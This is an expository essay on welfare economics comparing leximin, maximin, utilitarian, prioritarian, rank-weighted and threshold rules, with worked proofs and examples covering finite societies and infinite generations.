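Utilitarianism scores each profile by the sum of people's welfare, and maximin scores it by the minimum. If welfare can be any real number, no function, continuous or not, can assign scores that match leximin's ranking. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* credits this result to a 1988 book by the economist Hervé Moulin. We can prove it for two people by first supposing that a function W gives higher scores to the profiles leximin ranks higher.

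1. For every real number a, leximin ranks (a, a + 2) above (a, a + 1). So there is a gap between W(a, a + 1) and W(a, a + 2), and we can pick a fraction in that gap.
2. If b is higher than a, leximin ranks (b, b + 1) above (a, a + 2), because its minimum is higher. The gap for b therefore lies entirely above the gap for a, and the two fractions are different.
3. Every real number would then have its own fraction. But we can list all fractions in a sequence, and we can't do this with all real numbers, so W can't exist.

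The proof uses only leximin's ranking of distributions with different minima and one application of strong Pareto. For two people, these two facts follow from strong Pareto and Hammond equity, so no formula, continuous or not, can satisfy both conditions.

Under leximin, no equal state is exactly as good as (1, 9). The state (1, 1) is worse by strong Pareto, and any equal state above 1, such as (1.001, 1.001), is better. By contrast, (1, 9) is exactly as good as (1, 1) under maximin and (5, 5) under utilitarianism.

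Continuity would remove the difficulty by ensuring that a ranking has a numerical score, and d'Aspremont and Gevers sometimes assume it for that reason. Hammond's (1996) *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* corrects a theorem by Kevin Roberts that provides a continuous function whose strict rankings society must follow, though the function may not determine how society ranks states with equal values. Leximin still has a partial score of this kind, the minimum, since a state with a higher minimum is always better but states with equal minimums may not be equally good.

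A full score does exist if welfare takes only whole-number values. For n people, we can use the sum over everyone of

−(n + 1)^(−u),

where u is a person's welfare. With two people, (1, 5) scores about −0.3374, (1, 9) about −0.3334 and (2, 2) about −0.2222, which is the order leximin gives. Bob's gain from 5 to 9 raises the score slightly, but however much he gains, the score stays below −1/3 while Ann is at 1.

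The formula works in general. Suppose that at the first place where two sorted profiles differ, the number is m in the worse profile and at least m + 1 in the better one. The people at lower places contribute the same amount to both scores. In the worse profile, the person at this place alone subtracts (n + 1)^(−m) from the score. In the better profile, the people from this place upward number at most n and are all at m + 1 or higher, so together they subtract at most n/(n + 1) times (n + 1)^(−m). The better profile therefore has the higher score.

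The same formula works if a planner measures welfare in tenths of a unit and counts each tenth as 1. But the weights soon become unwieldy. With a thousand people, each full unit of welfare changes a person's contribution by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Whether a score can represent leximin depends on whether a countable list of profiles, meaning one we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, has an entry between any two profiles that leximin distinguishes. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) uses such a list to construct a score for a lexicographic ranking of whole-number sequences. With real-valued welfare, leximin would need a separate entry for every pair (a, a + 1) and (a, a + 2), and there are too many real numbers a for a countable list. Similarly, for infinite streams of welfare, *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying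 consequentialist equity axioms* finds that strict Hammond equity alone allows a score if and only if the set of possible welfare levels is countable.

### Leximin as the limit of inequality aversion

Continuous rules can still come as close to leximin as we like in any particular comparison. If all welfare levels are positive, we can rank profiles by their power mean,

M = ((u₁ʳ + … + uₙʳ) / n)^(1/r),

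where r is any number other than 0. This is the same family of rankings as the one based on u^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), with r equal to 1 − ρ. The power mean is the level at which an equal society would be exactly as good, so a lower r means giving up more average welfare for the sake of equality.

| r | Mean of (1, 5) | Mean of (1, 9) | Mean of (1.1, 1.1) | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.1 | (1, 9) |
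| −1 | 1.6667 | 1.8 | 1.1 | (1, 9) |
| −5 | 1.14862 | 1.14869 | 1.1 | (1, 9) |
| −10 | 1.07177 | 1.07177 | 1.1 | (1.1, 1.1) |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | (1.1, 1.1) |

At r = −10, the mean of (1, 9) is higher than the mean of (1, 5) by only about 0.00000001. This is enough to rank (1, 9) higher, because the ranking depends only on which mean is higher. Strong Pareto holds at every finite r, so (1, 9) always ranks above (1, 5), as it does under leximin. The two means become equal only in the limit as r goes to −∞, as under maximin.

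The family's values therefore converge to maximin, but its rankings converge to leximin. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) gives max-min welfare as the limit, which is correct only for the values. Bosmans credits the result about rankings to Hammond's *A note on extreme inequality aversion* (1975).

For negative r, a profile ranks higher if the sum of its terms uʳ is lower. Suppose two sorted profiles first differ at a place where the better one has x and the worse one has y. The terms below that place cancel. The remaining terms add up to at most n·xʳ in the better profile and at least yʳ in the worse one, so the better profile ranks higher whenever −r is greater than ln n / ln(x/y). For two people and the levels 1.1 and 1, this threshold is about 7.3, which is why the ranking in the table changes between r = −5 and r = −10.

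How low r must be depends on the pair we compare. It must be below about −70 for the levels 1.01 and 1, and below about −145 for 1.1 and 1 in a society of a million. No finite r is low enough for every pair. A power mean is continuous and satisfies strong Pareto, so by the three-way clash it must violate Hammond equity somewhere. At r = −10, for instance, it ranks (1, 9) above (1.01, 1.02).

Other families behave the same way. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* describes a weighted sum in which the worst-off person's level has weight 1, the second worst-off person's α, the third's α², and so on. As α falls to 0, the rankings converge to leximin. But *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* shows that without separability, extreme inequality aversion can lead to any rule that favours the higher minimum, however it breaks ties, and not only to leximin.

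Bosmans also questions whether leximin is the extreme of inequality aversion. The usual test measures only how much average welfare a rule would give up for perfect equality. A more demanding test also compares unequal states, using the Lorenz criterion. By this criterion, one state is less unequal than another if the poorest person, the poorest two, and so on have at least as large a share of the total, and a larger share in at least one case. For example, (10, 100, 100, 100) is less unequal than (11, 11, 1000, 1000). The power mean with r = −1 prefers the less unequal state, with a mean of about 30.8 against 21.8, but leximin prefers the more unequal one because 11 is higher than 10. Bosmans proves that on this test, no rule that satisfies strong Pareto is at least as averse to inequality as all the others.

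## What does leximin's absolute priority cost, and what are the alternatives?

Under leximin, a gain to Bob counts as long as Ann, who is worse off, loses nothing. If she loses even a hundredth of a unit, no gain to Bob or to a million other people can make up for it. Several other rules satisfy strong Pareto without giving the worse off absolute priority, but each violates some other condition that looks reasonable.

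### How conflicts between two people decide everything

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol can have x = (3, 5, 8) or y = (1, 6, 9). Ann is two units better off in x, and Bob and Carol are each one unit better off in y. Hammond equity ranks x and y through a third state, z = (2, 6, 8).

1. z is at least as good as y. Bob has 6 in both, so only Ann and Carol matter. Ann rises from 1 to 2, Carol falls from 9 to 8, and Ann is worse off than Carol either way.
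2. x is at least as good as z. Carol has 8 in both, Ann rises from 2 to 3, and Bob falls from 6 to 5.
3. By transitivity, x is at least as good as y, although two of the three people do worse in it.

Sen proved the general result in 1976. If a method of social choice satisfies unrestricted domain, independence, separability and the equity condition for two people, then the state that is better for the worst-off person is at least as good as the other, even if everyone else does better in the other. The proof uses neither strong Pareto nor anonymity, so a critic of leximin can't avoid the result by rejecting either of them.

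Sen thought it might be reasonable to put the worse-off person first in a community of two if we know nothing about the sizes of gains and losses. He doubted that this makes sense in a community of a billion where everyone else's interests conflict with the worst-off person's.

Like the utilitarian's complaint about the equity condition, this objection is weaker if we can't compare welfare differences. But we can still count people, and one against 999,999,999 looks lopsided whatever the sizes of the differences.

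Counting how many people gain doesn't give us an ordering, though. Under majority rule, (2, 3, 1) beats (1, 2, 3) because Ann and Bob gain, (3, 1, 2) beats (2, 3, 1) because Ann and Carol gain, and (1, 2, 3) beats (3, 1, 2) because Bob and Carol gain. So someone who can compare only levels has few alternatives to leximin, and the objection is strongest for someone who can also compare gains and losses. Sen didn't think the objection rescued utilitarianism, which can violate the equity condition even for two people, where that condition is most appealing.

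### Patients and pupils

Harsanyi attacked the difference principle in 1975 with three examples. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, but that it is common sense to give it to the other patient.

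Whether leximin agrees with the difference principle here depends on what we count in the profiles. Suppose we count only the years each patient has left, listing the healthy patient first. Treating the healthy patient gives (40, 0) and treating the cancer patient gives (0, 0.5). Maximin ranks these equally, and leximin gives the drug to the healthy patient, because 40 is more than 0.5. Harsanyi's verdict that the cancer patient gets the drug follows only if he would be worse off dying untreated than the healthy patient would be, perhaps because of what he has already suffered. If we subtract one unit for that, the profiles are (40, −1) and (0, −0.5), and both rules give the cancer patient the drug.

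The other two examples are harder to answer. In the first, a society can spend spare resources either on teaching higher mathematics to someone with an exceptional gift and an all-consuming interest, or on training someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. If the profiles are (20, 2) and (10, 2.1) respectively, leximin selects the training. In the second, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one disabled person, but society can pay for it only by denying higher education to others. Leximin requires the treatment however many people lose their education and however much they wanted it.

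Rawls defended such priorities by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi answered that we don't use someone as a means when we give a resource to somebody who needs it more. He added that if this did count as using someone, sacrificing one person's pressing need to another's minor one would violate Kant's principle even more.

Rawls also replied, in 1974, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it doesn't determine how doctors should treat their patients. Harsanyi pointed out that a health service must make the same choice for several hundred thousand patients, and asked at what number of people the principles of morality should change. This isn't quite fair to Rawls, who limited his principle to basic institutions and normal needs, not to large numbers. But leximin has neither limit, so the examples count fully against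 it.

Harsanyi thought maximin would agree with utilitarianism in most situations, and he was willing to use it as an approximation. If a study based on maximin found that the best top rate of income tax was 50%, he would infer that the utilitarian rate was no higher and presumably a little lower.

### A small loss at the bottom

A utilitarian can easily accept Harsanyi's examples, but an egalitarian may also have reasons to reject leximin. Sen's *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974) considers how to divide a fixed total income. Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 11 and 100. We take 40 from the richest and 0.1 from the poorest and give both amounts to the person in the middle, so the three incomes become 9.9, 51.1 and 60. The transfer from the poorest increases inequality slightly, but the transfer from the richest reduces it by much more.

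Sen's joint transfer axiom requires only that a pair of transfers like this be an improvement in at least one case. Maximin and leximin both violate it, because the poorest person always ends up with less. One rule that satisfies it gives the poorest person's income a weight of 3, the next poorest person's a weight of 2 and the richest person's a weight of 1. The weighted sum rises from 152 to 191.9. For a fixed total, this rule ranks distributions in the same order as the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

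Sen concluded that utilitarians leave out welfare levels and Rawlsians leave out welfare differences, though people who judge distributions typically care about both.

### Two kinds of tyranny

Giving up absolute priority also has a drawback. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, shows that anyone who denies that a tiny gain to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off must accept the maximin principle, if they also accept replication invariance. This condition requires the ranking to stay the same when every member of society is copied the same number of times.

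In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne state the conflict with two conditions, each very weak.

- **Non-aggregation.** If the worst-off are poor enough and the best-off rich enough, then for any gain to one of the worst-off, there is some loss so small that it would be better to impose it on all the best-off, however many they are.
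- **Aggregation.** In a large enough society, it is better to impose a small enough loss on one person if everyone else gains enough.

They prove that no ranking without cycles can satisfy both along with replication invariance. Suppose that a gain of 3 for a poor person justifies a loss of 1 for every rich person, and that a gain of 100 for each of four people justifies a loss of 3 for a fifth.

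1. Start with 100 people at 0 and 400 people at 200. Raise one of the poor to 3 and take 1 from each of the rich. This is an improvement by non-aggregation.
2. Do the same for the other 99 poor people. There are now 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100, and every step was an improvement.
3. Consider a society of five, with one person at 3 and four at 100. By aggregation, it would be better to have one at 0 and four at 200.
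4. By replication invariance, the same holds for 100 copies of this society. So it would be better to go back to the start.

Leximin never accepts a loss to the worst-off person, so it violates aggregation. Under utilitarianism, enough small losses always outweigh a single gain, which violates non-aggregation.

Asking only which options are permissible doesn't help either. Suppose all 101 states in the example are available, and we forbid any option that is worse than another under either principle. Each state except the last is worse than the next, and the last is worse than the first, so we would have to forbid all of them.

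Nagel and Scanlon suggested comparing people's complaints in pairs, and this satisfies both principles and replication invariance. A person's complaint against an option is what she would lose under it compared with the alternative, with losses to the badly off counting for more. An option is better if the strongest complaint against it is weaker. But Fleurbaey and colleagues show that such rankings can form a cycle. If we measure losses as differences in the square root of welfare, (1, 1, 15) is better than (1, 0, 17), which is better than (0, 0, 25), which is better than (1, 1, 15). In the last comparison, the strongest complaint against (1, 1, 15) is the third person's, √25 − √15, or about 1.13, while the strongest against (0, 0, 25) is only 1.

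### Does a fixed number have to gain, or a fixed share?

Sakamoto, whose characterisation of leximin also starts from a non-aggregation principle, asks how many people must gain before one person's small loss is acceptable. The answer could be a fixed number, such as five people, or a fixed share of the population, such as half.

| Who must gain | Without replication invariance | With replication invariance |
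|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | Conflicts with non-aggregation | Conflicts with non-aggregation |
| A fixed share of the population | Compatible with non-aggregation | Conflicts with non-aggregation |

The conflicts in the top row need only weak Pareto. The conflict in the bottom row generally also needs the Pigou-Dalton condition. The compatible combination is also consistent with strong Pareto, anonymity and Pigou-Dalton.

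An example with 51 poor people at 2 and 1,020 rich people at 200 shows why a fixed number fails. Suppose a gain of 3 for one poor person justifies a loss of 1 for every rich person, and a gain of 50 for any five people justifies a loss of 1 for one person.

1. Raise the poor by 3 units, one after another. They reach 5, and the rich fall by 51 units to 149.
2. Take 1 unit from a poor person and give 50 units to each of five rich people. Do this four times for every poor person, with a new group of five each time. That makes 204 groups, which include each of the 1,020 rich people exactly once.

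The poor are now at 1 and the rich at 199. By the two principles, every step left society at least as well off, but everybody has lost a unit, which contradicts weak Pareto. The argument works because a group of five is a tiny part of a large society, so each rich person has to gain only once. If half the population had to gain each time, the 204 sacrifices would bring the rich far more than they had lost, and there would be no contradiction.

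### Rules that count every gain

One response to these conflicts is to accept some aggregation and add up a concave function of each person's welfare, which rises more slowly as the person becomes better off. This is the usual formula for the Priority View. With square roots, raising Ann's welfare from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the sum. Strong Pareto holds because every gain increases the sum.

If we rank outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's levels, many trivial losses can still outweigh a large gain to Ann. Her rise from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the sum. Each person at 100 who loses 0.01 lowers it by about 0.0005, so 2,000 such losses are enough to outweigh her gain. A more concave function raises the number of losses needed, but that number is always finite.

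Harsanyi objected to any such function, because he had proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk and society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Sen replied that the theorem's utilities represent choices between gambles and need not measure how well off people are. He imagined someone who judges two people's welfare to be (2, 5) in one state and (0, 10) in another, and who prefers the first even though its total welfare is lower. That person can satisfy Harsanyi's axioms by assigning utilities of 0, 4, 7 and 10 to the welfare levels 0, 2, 5 and 10, which makes total utility 11 in the first state and 10 in the second. These utilities are a concave function of welfare, so the theorem doesn't rule out a concern for the worse-off.

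Another response is to weight people by their rank, as in Sen's example. Fleurbaey and colleagues double the weight at each step down, so in a society of three the weights are 1 for the best-off, 2 for the next and 4 for the worst-off. The worst-off person's weight always exceeds all the others combined, so a small gain for that person outweighs a loss of the same size to each of the others.

The rule violates replication invariance. It ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but when each population is duplicated, it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Fleurbaey and colleagues say it might make sense to be more averse to inequality in a larger society, since more people suffer from being at the bottom, but they find replication invariance quite compelling.

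Rank weights also make the strength of people's claims depend on how well off others are. Suppose Bob and Carol can have (2, 16) or (5, 8). The rule selects (2, 16) if Ann has 1 and (5, 8) if she has 6. The choice doesn't affect Ann, but when she has 6 she ranks between Bob and Carol, so Bob's weight is four times Carol's instead of twice.

In large societies, rank-weighted rules can come close to leximin. Sakamoto takes the square root of each person's well-being and weights it by rank, starting from the worst off, with weights that shrink by a factor of only 1.01 at each rank. In a society of a million, this rule prefers everybody at 100 to a state with one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and the other 999,000 at 300. One person's loss of ten units outweighs a total gain of almost 200 million units, because ranks above the first thousand have almost no weight.

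A threshold can also limit priority. Suppose we add up how far each person falls below, say, 5, prefer the state with the smaller total shortfall, and break ties by total welfare. This rule satisfies strong Pareto because a gain below the threshold reduces the shortfall and a gain above it raises total welfare. A gain of 0.01 to someone at 4 still outweighs any benefit to people above 5, but that priority ends once everyone reaches the threshold. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the conflict they identify depends on aggregating benefits to the very rich. They suggest requiring aggregation only if those who gain remain below some level, though they don't endorse this or any other solution.

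Sakamoto combines a threshold with an average:

V = w · (sum of uᵢ − t over everyone below t) + (1 − w) · (average welfare),

where t is the threshold and w is a weight between 0 and 1, which may vary with the size of the population. If w is 0.2, one unit for a person below the threshold counts about as much as a quarter of a unit for everybody in a large society, however many people that is. This keeps small losses from adding up without limit, and it also keeps the worst-off person from having a veto.

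Sakamoto himself points out that the rule can approve a terrible sacrifice. With w at 0.2 and the threshold at 0, it ranks a large society with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 above one with that person at 0 and everyone else at 100, with scores of about 140 and 80. He calls the first society Omelas, after the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. He considers capping how much the welfare of the better-off can add to the average, but then large gains to people who are already well off would count for almost nothing.

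The next table shows how the rules rank P = (1, 4, 16) and Q = (1, 8, 9). Ann has one unit in both, Bob has four more in Q, and Carol has seven more in P.

| Rule | Score of P | Score of Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Leximin (second-lowest level) | 4 | 8 | Q |
| Sum of welfare | 21 | 18 | P |
| Sum of square roots | 7 | 6.83 | P |
| Rank weights of 4, 2 and 1 | 28 | 29 | Q |
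| Total shortfall below 5 (lower is better) | 5 | 4 | Q |
| Sakamoto's rule, with t = 5 and w = 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | P |

Only maximin ranks P and Q equally. Some of the other verdicts depend on which function or threshold we choose. If we add up −1/u instead of square roots, Q ranks higher. If we lower the shortfall threshold from 5 to 4, both profiles fall short by 3, and P ranks higher because its total is larger.

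The rules also differ in which general conditions they satisfy.

| Rule | Can fixed gains to half the population outweigh a small loss to the worst-off? | Does a large gain to a poor person outweigh tiny losses to any number of rich people? | Do unaffected people have no influence? | Does replication invariance hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of square roots | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
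| Rank weights that double | Not if the gains go to the top half of a large society | Yes | No | No |
| Absolute priority below a threshold | Not if the gains are above the threshold | Yes, if the rich stay above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Sakamoto's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Sakamoto's rule will appeal to someone who cares most about the first two columns, but it treats a village and a country differently even if the country consists of identical copies of the village. Leximin avoids this by never letting anyone's gains outweigh a loss to the worst-off.

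### Priority that changes with the times

All the rules so far fix in advance how much priority the worst-off receive, but doctors sometimes vary it with the circumstances. In normal times they often treat the sickest first, but in a disaster they may prioritize the patients most likely to survive. The primary goal of New York's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in an influenza pandemic was to save the most lives, and Italian doctors adopted a similar aim for intensive care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic.

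Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, study rules that give the worst-off more priority as society's overall welfare rises. Simply switching between two rules at a welfare threshold can lead to inconsistency. Suppose a planner has one ventilator for two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 0.1 and 0.5. The ventilator would double either patient's chance. The planner uses the average when welfare is below 0.4 and maximin otherwise. Under the average, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 0.55, so the planner should have used maximin. Under maximin, the weaker patient gets it and welfare is 0.2, so the planner should have used the average.

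To avoid this, they require the welfare level that sets the priority to be the same as the level that results from it. In their main example, welfare v is the number that solves

v = (1 − v) · average + v · minimum.

The higher v is, the more weight the minimum gets. Solving for v gives v = average / (1 + average − minimum). Suppose there are many patients, with the same chances of survival as before, and enough ventilators for 60% of them.

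| Share of weaker patients | Who gets priority | Average chance | Lowest chance | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Weaker patients | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.474 |
| 10% | Stronger patients | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.458 |
| 40% | Weaker patients | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 40% | Stronger patients | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.416 |

It is better to treat weak patients first when they make up less than 20% of all patients, and to start with the strong when the weak make up more than that. With fewer ventilators, this threshold is lower.

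This example satisfies strong Pareto as long as someone's chance of survival is below 1, because every gain raises the average and the average always has some weight. The general family of rules doesn't guarantee strong Pareto, since Echenique and colleagues require only monotonicity and weak Pareto. Maximin itself belongs to the family, as the case in which the priority never changes.

The axiom behind these rules is increasing inequality aversion. If society prefers an unequal profile to an equal one, it must still do so when we shrink both by the same factor. So if it prefers (1, 9) to (4, 4), it must also prefer (0.1, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.4). Echenique and colleagues think inequality is tolerable when it is needed for survival but not in times of abundance.

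They also characterise rules for the opposite view, that the worst-off need priority most when they have least. Under one such rule, society follows maximin until the worst-off person reaches a threshold, then ranks states by the sum of welfare. They suggest vaccination as an example, since a government might protect the most vulnerable while immunity is low and look for the most efficient schedule later. The mathematics doesn't settle which direction is right, and the answer may depend on the good. Ventilators are scarce and indivisible, and a patient who doesn't get one may die, so spreading help thinly isn't possible. With income, a government can cut everybody's a little to keep the poorest from ruin.

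### What people choose when asked

In *The tyranny puzzle in social preferences*, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2015) used a questionnaire to study how people handle the conflict between aggregation and priority. Most participants rejected absolute priority for the worst-off, and most also rejected letting small benefits to many well-off people outweigh a sacrifice by the worst-off. Few of them would therefore accept Hammond equity once they saw its implications for large groups, but sums of a concave function would not satisfy them either.

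These answers make it hard for the participants to hold a consistent view, but they don't show which judgments the participants should give up. People can reject both tyrannies without contradiction if they give up replication invariance and let the size of the population affect the ranking, as Sakamoto does. Hardly anyone has a firm intuition about replication invariance.

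## Does the repair work for infinitely many generations?

Leximin requires sorting people from worst-off to best-off, which can be impossible in an infinite population. Orderings of infinite populations that satisfy strong Pareto and Hammond equity exist, but on many welfare scales nobody can describe one.

### Streams without an end

Economists who study growth and saving work with infinite populations because an economy has no natural end date. They describe a policy by an endless stream of welfare levels, one for each generation. Alcantud and García-Sanz (2010), in *Evaluations of infinite utility streams*, mention infinitely repeated games as another source of such streams.

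Many of these economists want to treat generations equally. *Ordering Infinite Utility Streams* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2005) traces this aim to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Discounting future welfare, as many economic models do, violates this principle, because it ranks (2, 1, 1, 1, …) above (1, 2, 1, 1, …).

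Maximin treats generations equally, but it works less well for infinite streams than for finite profiles. An infinite stream may have no lowest welfare level, so we rank streams by their greatest lower bound, the highest number that no generation falls below. Suppose generation t has welfare 1/t, and a reform doubles everyone's welfare. The greatest lower bound is zero both before and after the reform, so maximin ranks the two streams equally even though every generation gains.

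| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | Greatest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | … | 0 |
| After | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | … | 0 |

Every generation gains, but in both streams the levels come as close to 0 as we like, so maximin ranks the streams equally and violates even weak Pareto. If there were only 1,000 generations, the reform would raise the minimum from 0.001 to 0.002, and maximin would count it as an improvement.

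Maximin still counts a change as an improvement if every generation gains at least 0.1, because the greatest lower bound of welfare rises by at least 0.1. Weak Pareto also holds if welfare levels are whole numbers with a fixed minimum, because every stream then has a lowest level.

Leximin can't be applied by sorting here, because the streams in the table have no lowest level to start from. Sorting can also fail for a stream that has a lowest level. *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams* (Asheim and Zuber, 2011) gives the example (1, 0, 0, …). The sorted list would start with infinitely many zeros and never reach the 1.

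### Strong Pareto against anonymity

Strong Pareto and anonymity are compatible in a finite society. In an infinite one, they conflict if anonymity covers every possible rearrangement. Suppose infinitely many generations have welfare 0, infinitely many have welfare 1, and generation 1 rises from 0 to 1. Strong Pareto ranks the new distribution higher, but anonymity ranks the two equally because the new one is a rearrangement of the old.

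| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| After | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

Strong Pareto implies that the second stream is better. But each stream has infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones, so we can get the second by rearranging the first. Generation 1 takes the level of generation 2, each even generation takes the level of the next even generation, and each odd generation from 3 onward takes the level of the previous odd generation. Anonymity therefore implies that the two streams are equally good. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit the conflict to Luc Van Liedekerke.

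Full anonymity can also conflict with weak Pareto. Asheim and Zuber adapt an example from Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel in which everyone gains, yet the new distribution is only a rearrangement of the old one.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 3/4 | … |
| After | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | … |

Both streams contain 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … and 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, …, each exactly once.

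Economists usually respond by weakening anonymity to cover only rearrangements of finitely many generations. This finite anonymity is compatible with strong Pareto because rearranging finitely many welfare levels leaves their total unchanged, so it can't make some generations better off without making others worse off.

Goodman and Lederman doubt that finite anonymity is impartial enough, because a ranking can satisfy it and still depend on the order in which generations live. They use a different condition, permutation invariance, under which the ranking of two streams stays the same if we rearrange both in the same way. Together with strong Pareto, it rules out any complete ranking, a result they credit to Amanda Askell. Take three streams:

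- A = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
- B = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- C = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is A without its first 1.

1. If we swap generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, A becomes B and B becomes A. If A were better than B, B would also be better than A, so a complete ranking must rank them equally.
2. A is better than C by strong Pareto, so B is better than C.
3. If we swap generations 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, B becomes C and C becomes B. So C is better than B, which is a contradiction.

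Goodman and Lederman accept strong Pareto and permutation invariance but give up completeness. A complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto must depend on which generations have which levels.

### Orderings that nobody has constructed

Bossert and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2007, start from a version of leximin that compares only some streams. Stream x is at least as good as stream y if, for some date n,

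- leximin ranks the first n generations of x at least as high as the first n of y, and
- every later generation is at least as well off in x as in y.

This rule ranks (2, 1, 2/3, …) above (1, 1/2, 1/3, …), although neither stream has a lowest level. It doesn't rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because after every date some generations do better in the first stream and others do better in the second.

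They prove that an ordering of streams satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Hammond equity if and only if it agrees with this partial leximin wherever partial leximin ranks two streams. Such orderings exist because any transitive but incomplete ranking can be completed, by a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn in a version by Arrow. If two streams are unranked, we can rank them either way, add whatever transitivity then requires, and go on to the next pair. But there are far too many pairs to go through one by one, so the theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which says that we can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets even without a rule for picking. Bossert and colleagues acknowledge that they don't construct any of these orderings.

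Luc Lauwers and William Zame later showed that this was unavoidable. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, report that a weaker form of the axiom of choice, though enough for almost everything else economists do, is not enough to prove that an ordering satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity exists.

Greinecker and Nielsen prove that some of these orderings tie two streams only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. If we drew every generation's welfare at random between 0 and 1, the chance that such an ordering ties two streams would be zero. Under maximin the chance would be 100%, because each stream would almost surely contain welfare levels as close to 0 as we like, which makes both greatest lower bounds 0.

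Lauwers proved that any such ordering would yield a non-Ramsey set. Suppose we colour every infinite set of dates red or blue. The collection of red sets is non-Ramsey if every infinite set of dates has both a red infinite subset and a blue one. The known proofs that such colourings exist use the axiom of choice or a similar principle.

If welfare is always 0 or 1, an ordering produces such a colouring as follows. Each infinite set of dates s₁ < s₂ < s₃ < … defines two streams. In stream P, the generations from s₁ up to s₂ have 1, those from s₂ up to s₃ have 0, those from s₃ up to s₄ have 1, and so on. Stream Q has the opposite levels, and everyone before s₁ has 0 in both. We colour the set red if the ordering ranks Q above P, and blue if it doesn't.

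- If the set is red, we drop s₁. The new P is the old Q. The new Q is the old P without its first block of ones, which is worse by strong Pareto. The new P is therefore better than the new Q, so the smaller set is blue.
- If the set is blue, we keep only s₂, s₃, s₆, s₇, s₁₀, s₁₁, and so on. The new Q has all the ones of the old P except the first block, plus infinitely many others. By finite anonymity we can move the first block of ones to some of these extra places, so the new Q is better than the old P. The new P has only some of the ones of the old Q, so it is worse than the old Q. The new Q is therefore better than the new P, and the smaller set is red.

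### What a floor makes possible

That argument requires finite anonymity. In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, Ram Sewak Dubey and Giorgio Laguzzi examine what we can construct without finite anonymity and find that the answer depends on which welfare levels are possible.

They construct an ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and strict Hammond equity when the levels are well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty set of levels has a lowest member, as with the whole numbers from 1 upwards. Taking each level as a threshold, we write 1 for every generation at or below it and 0 for every generation above it. We compare two streams at the lowest threshold, generation by generation, then at the next threshold, and so on. At the first difference, the stream with the 0 is better.

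| Threshold | Code of (2, 3, 5, 5, …) | Code of (1, 9, 5, 5, …) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0, 0, 0, … |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0, 0, 0, … |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, … | 1, 0, 0, 0, … |

The codes differ at threshold 1 for generation 1, so (2, 3, 5, 5, …) is better, as Hammond equity requires. Generation 2's much higher level in the other stream first affects the codes at threshold 3, after the comparison has been decided. Strong Pareto holds because a gain can only change a 1 to a 0.

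However, the rule isn't anonymous, because it checks earlier generations first at each threshold. It ranks (2, 1, 1, 1, …) above (1, 9, 9, 9, …), since generation 1 is above the lowest threshold only in the first. Compared with the second, the first gives generation 1 one more unit and every other generation eight fewer. Leximin applied to the first two generations, or to any larger number of them, ranks the two the other way. So this rule satisfies the equity axiom but is a poor substitute for leximin.

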